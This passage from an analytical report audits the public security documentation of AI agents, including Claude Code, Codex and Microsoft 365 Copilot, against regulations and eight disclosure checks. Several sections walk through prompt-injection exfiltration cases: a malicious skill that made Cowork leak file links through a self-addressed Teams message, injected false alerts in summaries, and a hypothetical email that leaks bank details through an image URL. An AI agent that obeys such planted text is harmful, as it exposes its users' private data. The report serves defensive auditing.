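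New York's RAISE Act is also binding and takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Neither law requires a product's maker to publish its trust boundaries, ordinary injection risks or bounty exclusions. The mail assistant's vendor licenses its model, so it would normally not be a frontier developer.

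### The duties and the gaps

In the table, CRA means the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. The rows are written for a mail assistant with a phone app and a current version that the vendor first offers in the EU after December 11, 2027. For version 4.2, the vendor has only the reporting duty under the CRA unless it substantially modifies that version after that date. If the assistant runs only as a website, the CRA rows probably don't apply.

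| Part of the security contract | Rule | Who receives the information | From when | What the mail assistant's users may still not get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected assets | CRA risk assessment (binding) | Regulator, on request | December 11, 2027 | A full list of what the vendor protects. Annex II promises only information about security properties |
| Trusted parties and trust boundaries | CRA risk assessment and technical documentation (binding) | Regulator, on request | December 11, 2027 | The boundary table, including which protections depend on the model |
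| Attackers considered | CRA risk assessment (binding) | Regulator, on request | December 11, 2027 | A list of attackers the design doesn't resist |
| Significant accepted risks | CRA Annex II (binding) | Users | December 11, 2027 | Success rates, review dates and risks below the threshold |
| Other unresolved threats | UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 (voluntary) | Users, through the operator | No legal start date | Any right to demand the information |
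| User's duties | CRA Annex II (binding) | Users | December 11, 2027 | A warning when they switch on automatic sending |
| How to report a flaw | CRA Annexes I and II (binding) | Users and researchers | December 11, 2027 | A bounty, or public reasons for declining a report |
| Exploited flaws and severe incidents | CRA Article 14 (binding) | Response team, ENISA and affected users | September 11, 2026 | Notice of attacks that researchers have only demonstrated |
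| Fixed flaws | CRA Annex I (binding) | The public | December 11, 2027 | A complete list of unfixed flaws |
| Limits of the underlying model | AI Act Article 53 (binding) | The assistant's vendor, as a business customer | August 2, 2025, with later dates for older models | The same information, unless the vendor passes it on |
| Tested robustness and cybersecurity | AI Act Article 13, high-risk systems only (binding) | Business customers | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | All of it, because an ordinary mail assistant isn't high-risk |
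| Catastrophic risks of the model | SB 53 and the RAISE Act (binding) | The public and state officials | January 1, 2026 in California, January 1, 2027 in New York | Anything about the theft of an ordinary user's mail |

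## Checking a published security contract

Vendors send most of their legally required documentation to regulators, so a company deciding whether to connect its mailboxes to an agent usually has only the vendor's public pages to judge by. The eight checks below test whether those pages give a reader enough information. A buyer can do most of them by reading, but the sixth needs a test account. An auditor should also save a dated copy of every page, because vendors edit them. The seventh check matters most to a researcher because it predicts whether the vendor will accept a report.

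| Check | What counts as a pass | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The vendor names its boundaries | The reader can list the lines that untrusted text or commands must not cross unchecked | General praise of the product's security |
| 2. It states what enforces each one | Code, a model or a person's approval, under the default settings | A safeguard described only for an optional mode |
| 3. It names the attackers | Each by what they control, such as a web page or a downloaded project, including any the design doesn't fully resist | "Malicious actors" |
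| 4. It lists accepted risks one by one | Each has an effect and the conditions under which it can happen | "AI can make mistakes" |
| 5. Rates come with a test method | Number of attempts, kind of attacker and product version | "More resistant than before" |
| 6. Prompts match the documents | Every action that supposedly needs approval produces a prompt describing it | A prompt that leaves out a serious effect |
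| 7. The bounty scope matches both | Breaking a documented promise qualifies, and the documents disclose what the bounty excludes | An exclusion broad enough to cover a promise |
| 8. Pages have dates and a record of changes | A reader can tell what the vendor promised on a given day | A current page with no history |

### Results for three products

The three products are two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and an office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot's Cowork feature carries out longer tasks, which can include sending messages.

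The marks are based mainly on one security page per product: Anthropic's for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex and Microsoft's overview for Copilot. The Cowork marks are also based on the approval promise on a Microsoft help page, as quoted in PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* in May 2026, and the date on a support page from Microsoft (2026). The bounty marks are based on the 2026 rules compared earlier. "Partial" means the reader learns only part of the answer or needs another page for the rest.

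| Check | Claude Code | Codex | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the copy | November 24, 2026 | June 7, 2026 | December 2025, and April and May 2026 for Cowork |
| 1. Boundaries | Pass: "Working directory boundary" | Pass: "write permissions limited to the active workspace" | Pass: "can only access resources the user already has permission to access" |
| 2. Enforcement | Partial: many safeguards apply "In Manual mode", which isn't the default | Pass: "OS-level mechanisms enforce sandbox policies" | Partial: classifiers "detect and reduce" injections, but the page doesn't explain what triggers an approval |
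| 3. Attackers | Partial: someone "inserting malicious text", with no statement of where | Pass: "a malicious project" and "hostile DNS" | Fail: "the attacker", with no statement of who that is |
| 4. Accepted risks | Partial: a few specific warnings, then "no system is completely immune to all attacks" | Pass: "reduces DNS rebinding risk, but it does not eliminate it" | Fail: answers "might not always be accurate" |
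| 5. Rates | Fail: "significantly reduce risk", with no figure | Fail: "reduces exposure to prompt injection", with no figure | Partial: an outside firm tested "nine Copilot implementations", but the page gives no rate |
| 6. Prompts | Partial: project servers "have their own approval prompt", which some sessions skip | Partial: read-only "until you explicitly trust the working directory", but trust can also start a server | Fail: asks before actions "like sending an email", but not if the recipient is the user |
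| 7. Bounty scope | Partial: excludes "issues related to model content and responses", which may cover injection | Partial: covers hijacked agents, but only if the attack works at least half the time | Partial: covers injection, except where Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations" |
| 8. Dates and changes | Fail: no date, though a linked page "covers earlier versions" | Partial: no date, but some changes carry version numbers, as in "supported through Codex 0.114" | Partial: "Last updated: April 2026" on one Cowork page, with no list of changes in the overview |

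The copies come from different times, and a vendor may have corrected a fault since then, so a buyer should repeat the checks on the current pages.

Codex scores best mainly because OpenAI describes remaining risks where they arise. In DNS rebinding, for example, an attacker's web address passes a safety check and then changes to point at a private machine. OpenAI explains what it would take to prevent this completely and gives administrators who face such attackers a practical step, which is to add network controls at a lower level. The page is long, though, and someone who reads only the defaults at the top will miss most of these warnings.

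Anthropic is just as candid about the working directory. It explains that this boundary is a permission prompt, so a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. But Anthropic describes how six of the page's safeguards work in Manual mode, while interactive sessions start in auto mode. A new user could easily assume the list describes the default behavior.

Copilot's main boundary stops an attacker from reaching files the user can't open. That protects colleagues' files, but it wouldn't have helped the mail assistant's user, whose bank statement was in their own mailbox. Microsoft also says that its classifiers "detect and block" injection attacks, then says in the same passage that they "detect and reduce" them. The second claim is safer to believe. A buyer has to go to an outside firm for a list of who might attack. PromptArmor's guide to Cowork lists skills,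 emails and Teams messages, including those from guests outside the company, as routes for hostile text.

Copilot's page omits an accepted risk already seen with the mail assistant, a distorted summary. *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes how researchers at Permiso used text in an email to put false security alerts into Copilot's summaries. The copy of Microsoft's page is older than Permiso's finding, but Microsoft already discussed injection there and could have named this effect.

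None of the three passes the check on attack success rates. Microsoft comes closest on its own page, because it names the testing firm, Casaba Security, and says where to download a third-party assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI have published attack success rates, but in system cards and articles that a buyer has to find and match to the right model. OpenAI's original Codex system card lists prompt injection among four product-specific risks, but someone configuring Codex has no particular reason to open it.

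### Facts spread over several pages

A reader can find these gaps by taking a question a user would ask and counting the pages needed to answer it. For example, a Claude Code user might ask, "Will it ask me before it writes outside my project folder?" The full answer is spread over three pages, though each may be accurate. The security page gives the answer for Manual mode, a second page explains which mode a session starts in, and a third lists which actions Claude Code approves outright in auto mode, which it sends to the reviewing model and which it still asks the user about.

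When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, a setup phase comes before the agent starts work. According to the security page, setup can use the network to install the project's dependencies, and any secrets the user has configured are available only then. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* states that setup scripts have "full internet access". Together, the pages show that the phase with the secrets is also the phase with unrestricted internet access, though neither states this directly. Removing the secrets before the agent starts protects them from an agent that a web page has hijacked, but a malicious package installed during setup could presumably still read them and send them out.

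The two pages also cover network access for Codex on the user's own computer. By default, its commands have no network access, and web searches use stored results. If the user turns on network access for commands, traffic is unrestricted unless they also turn on a separate proxy, which is off by default. OpenAI writes elsewhere that it doesn't run Codex internally with open-ended outbound access. Its own policy blocks some destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Buyers should look for this kind of page, because a vendor's own configuration is good evidence of what it considers safe. Another OpenAI page advises people who want a wider or narrower trust boundary to change the default sandbox and approval settings instead of adding exceptions one at a time.

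Cowork's approval promise appears in at least four strengths:

| Page | Wording |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's instructions for users | "asks for your permission before taking sensitive actions" |
| Microsoft's responsible AI questions | "doesn't execute sensitive actions without your explicit consent" |
| Microsoft's *Application card* | "pauses before performing a sensitive action" |
| Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works* | Such actions "typically pause for approval" |

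Only the word "typically" leaves room for exceptions, and none are listed with it. The responsible AI page discloses one, a "Don't ask again" option that skips the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation. An auditor should compare such sentences and hold the vendor to the strongest, since a customer may have relied on it. OpenClaw's pages conflicted in the same way over whether commands needed approval.

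### Passing on paper and failing in use

PromptArmor tested Cowork's promise in May 2026. A user had uploaded a skill in which five of the 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork collected links that let anyone who had them download the user's files, and put them in a Teams message to the user. When the user opened the message, it loaded images from the attacker's server, which revealed the links to the attacker. Cowork didn't ask for approval before sending the message because it doesn't ask when the recipient is the user, and users had no setting to change this.

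The attack worked in all five trials. If its true success rate were 55 percent, five successes in a row would happen only about one time in twenty, so the rate in that setup was probably higher. Willison (2026), commenting on the report, wrote that preventing data exfiltration is the biggest challenge in designing such systems.

Microsoft gave "sending an email" as an example of a sensitive action without excluding any recipient, so a customer who trusted the sentence would have thought this route was closed. Microsoft could argue that a message to oneself isn't sensitive, since nobody else receives it, but that would be reasonable only if opening a message had no side effects.

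A code error caused another failure. Microsoft states on its security page that Copilot respects sensitivity labels and inherits a company's data loss prevention policies, which restrict where labeled documents can go. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a February 3 advisory in which Microsoft admitted that a "code issue" had let Copilot use items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Customers had reported the problem on January 21. Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026) reports that Copilot Chat summarized the confidential emails.

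These failures should be graded differently. With the labels, Microsoft had described the intended behavior correctly, but the product didn't follow it. A document shouldn't fail for a bug the vendor admits, though a buyer should note that customers were exposed for at least 13 days. With the self-addressed messages, the product worked as designed and the description was wrong. The same was true of Antigravity, where Google's documentation named the wrong folder.

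Some promises fail because they depend on a condition that may not be met. OpenAI writes that destructive calls to connected tools "always require approval when the tool advertises a destructive annotation". The annotation is a label supplied with the tool. If the developer omits it, through carelessness or malice, the promise doesn't cover that tool's destructive calls. A buyer should ask who controls each condition attached to a word like "always" or "never".

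#### Disclaimers and impossible advice

A blanket disclaimer can cancel a specific promise. For personal accounts, Microsoft says Copilot will ask for approval or hand back control for sensitive actions. But in a preview notice on the same page, Microsoft "makes no warranties, expressed or implied, with respect to the information provided here". A reader can't tell whether the approval step is a commitment or a description that may already be out of date. Anthropic's statement that no system is immune to all attacks is less of a problem because it doesn't disclaim the specific descriptions.

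Microsoft also deserves some credit for warning on that page that Copilot may be "deceived by malicious hidden instructions". It tells users to monitor results closely, but this advice would have failed in PromptArmor's test. Cowork's record of the task never displayed the hostile content of the message, even when the tester expanded it. A careful user would naturally check what Cowork had sent by opening the message in Teams, and opening it leaked the files.

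OpenAI tells people who give Codex internet access to always review its outputs and work log. This review can catch bad code before anyone uses it, but it comes too late to prevent the theft of secrets and can only help the user identify which passwords to change. Anthropic advises users to review suggested commands before approving them, but in auto mode a model reviews most commands and the user may never see them.

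#### A gap in the mail assistant's own contract

The sixth check also finds a fault in the running example. To check the vendor's promise that no message leaves without approval, a tester should try a message to a stranger, a reply in an existing conversation, a message to the user's own address and one produced by a scheduled summary. If the approval window appears all four times, the vendor's promise holds, but a hostile email could still get the assistant to write the user a harmless-looking note containing an image whose web address includes details from the bank statement. The window shows the user's own address and ordinary text, so the user approves. When their mail program loads the image, it sends those details to the attacker.

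The vendor's rule about web addresses doesn't help, because it covers only the assistant's own browser. The vendor should remove remote images from everything the assistant writes and add a row to the boundary table for other programs that open its output. A buyer who only compared the prompt with the documents would have approved this product, so buyers should also trace the data to the last program or person that reads it.

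### Two wider measurements

The vendors in the comparison document more than most. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025. It covers general-purpose products that can do most of a task on their own and that people can use without programming skills. It has 45 fields for each agent, eight of them on safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 agents, no information was found for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56 percent. The share was 66 percent for enterprise agents, 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat agents.

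| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Operates a bug bounty or a vulnerability disclosure program | 18 |
| Documents a sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Documents no guardrails | 9 |
| Discloses no results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| Has no public information on outside testing | 23 |
| Has a system card for the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |

Far more vendors invite reports of flaws than publish their own test results. The last row is especially important for a buyer because an agent's tools and permissions can create risks that tests of the model alone would miss. The four agents in that row are Claude Code, Codex, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But Staufer and colleagues' case study of ChatGPT Agent counts only two such cards, so even specialists can have trouble keeping track of what vendors have published.

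Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, yet its security page passes only one of the eight checks here. These results are compatible because Staufer and colleagues recorded whether information existed anywhere in public, while the checks test whether someone reading the security documents would find it and could rely on it. The Index team did not test agent behavior, so a field could contain a false statement. The team may also have missed some documents, particularly those in languages other than English and Mandarin. Each developer had four weeks to correct its entry, but the team received substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

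*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from training data to incident reports. Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The average score was about 41, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14. Several indicators match the checks in this section, including a public bounty that covers the model, a protocol for reporting security incidents and a change log.

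The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the set of companies changed and so did the indicators. The team replaced 55 indicators, changed 36 and kept only nine, and it made some requirements stricter. Some companies did stop disclosing facts they had published before. Scores also depend on effort, since companies could respond to their first scores, and doing so raised them by almost 10 points on average.

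Microsoft declined to take part, so the Index has no score for it. One company that declined, which Wan and colleagues don't name, said this kind of transparency doesn't suit businesses that sell to enterprises. But the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on enterprises. The bigger limit for someone choosing an agent is that the Index scores a company's practices around one flagship model. A company can score high without having described the boundaries of a particular product, and may score low because it says nothing about its training data, which has little to do with mailbox security.

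### Does detailed disclosure help attackers?

A vendor's security team may object that a contract detailed enough to pass these checks would help attackers. The best evidence for this objection comes from Copilot. A cofounder of Aim Security told Fortune (2025) that its researchers took about three months to reverse engineer the product in the work that uncovered EchoLeak. A detailed public description of Copilot's internals might have shortened that work, and without one, a less patient attacker might have given up.

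But secrecy didn't keep the flaw from being found. An attacker can open an account on any product on general sale and experiment, as researchers do, and a criminal group can spread the cost of that work over thousands of victims. Most customers have neither the time nor the skill to experiment, so vague documentation hinders them more than it hinders a determined attacker.

How much a description helps an attacker also depends on what enforces the limit. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. A correctly written send function that refuses unapproved addresses meets a similar standard, because knowing the rule doesn't let an attacker break it. A filter that relies on a model may not meet it, because someone who knows which phrases the filter flags can avoid them. The objection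 is therefore much stronger for the details of such filters.

Large vendors already publish many details of their security designs. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), which describes the defenses of Chrome's agent, names indirect prompt injection as the main new threat to agentic browsers. Google Cloud explains that a separate model checks each proposed action and sees only metadata about it. An attacker learns from this that text on a web page won't reach the checker directly, though they might try to influence the metadata. OpenAI goes further and publishes the default policy for the model that can review Codex's approval requests. These decisions suggest that both companies consider the risk of helping attackers acceptable, but they don't show that the risk is absent.

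Staufer and colleagues considered the same worry about their Index, that it might guide attackers toward poorly protected agents. They answered that they had reported only public information and no new vulnerabilities. That is a good defense for an index, but a vendor can't use it because its disclosures may contain information that wasn't public before.

Vendors need a different rule, one that lets them withhold a detail if knowing it would not change a careful user's decisions. The two columns below divide the mail assistant's details by this rule.

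| The vendor may withhold | It should still publish |
|---|---|
| The text of the 1,200 hostile test emails | The success rates, number of attempts, kind of attacker and version |
| The phrases and thresholds a filter uses | That the filter is a model, and how often it misses an attack |
| The steps for reproducing an unfixed flaw | The effect, the settings it needs and a workaround |
| The signals that reveal a hijacked account | Whether the vendor monitors for hijacking and how it will alert users |

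An auditor may need some of the left column, and the vendor can share it under a confidentiality agreement. This shouldn't replace the right column, because a user deciding whether to connect a mailbox gets no help from a document that only an auditor has read. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly lead to information being disclosed privately, and argues that this can't create the same trust as public disclosure. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the review covered 13 providers and more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Its evidence concerns the social impact of models more than product security.

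Exceptions to a promise are the hardest details to publish. Disclosing that Cowork sends messages to the user without approval would have shown attackers a useful route, but it would also have told customers that the promise they were relying on was incomplete. If a vendor can't safely publish an exception because attackers would use it at once, the product has an unfixed flaw. The vendor should close the route, or switch the feature off until it can, instead of leaving the broader promise in place.
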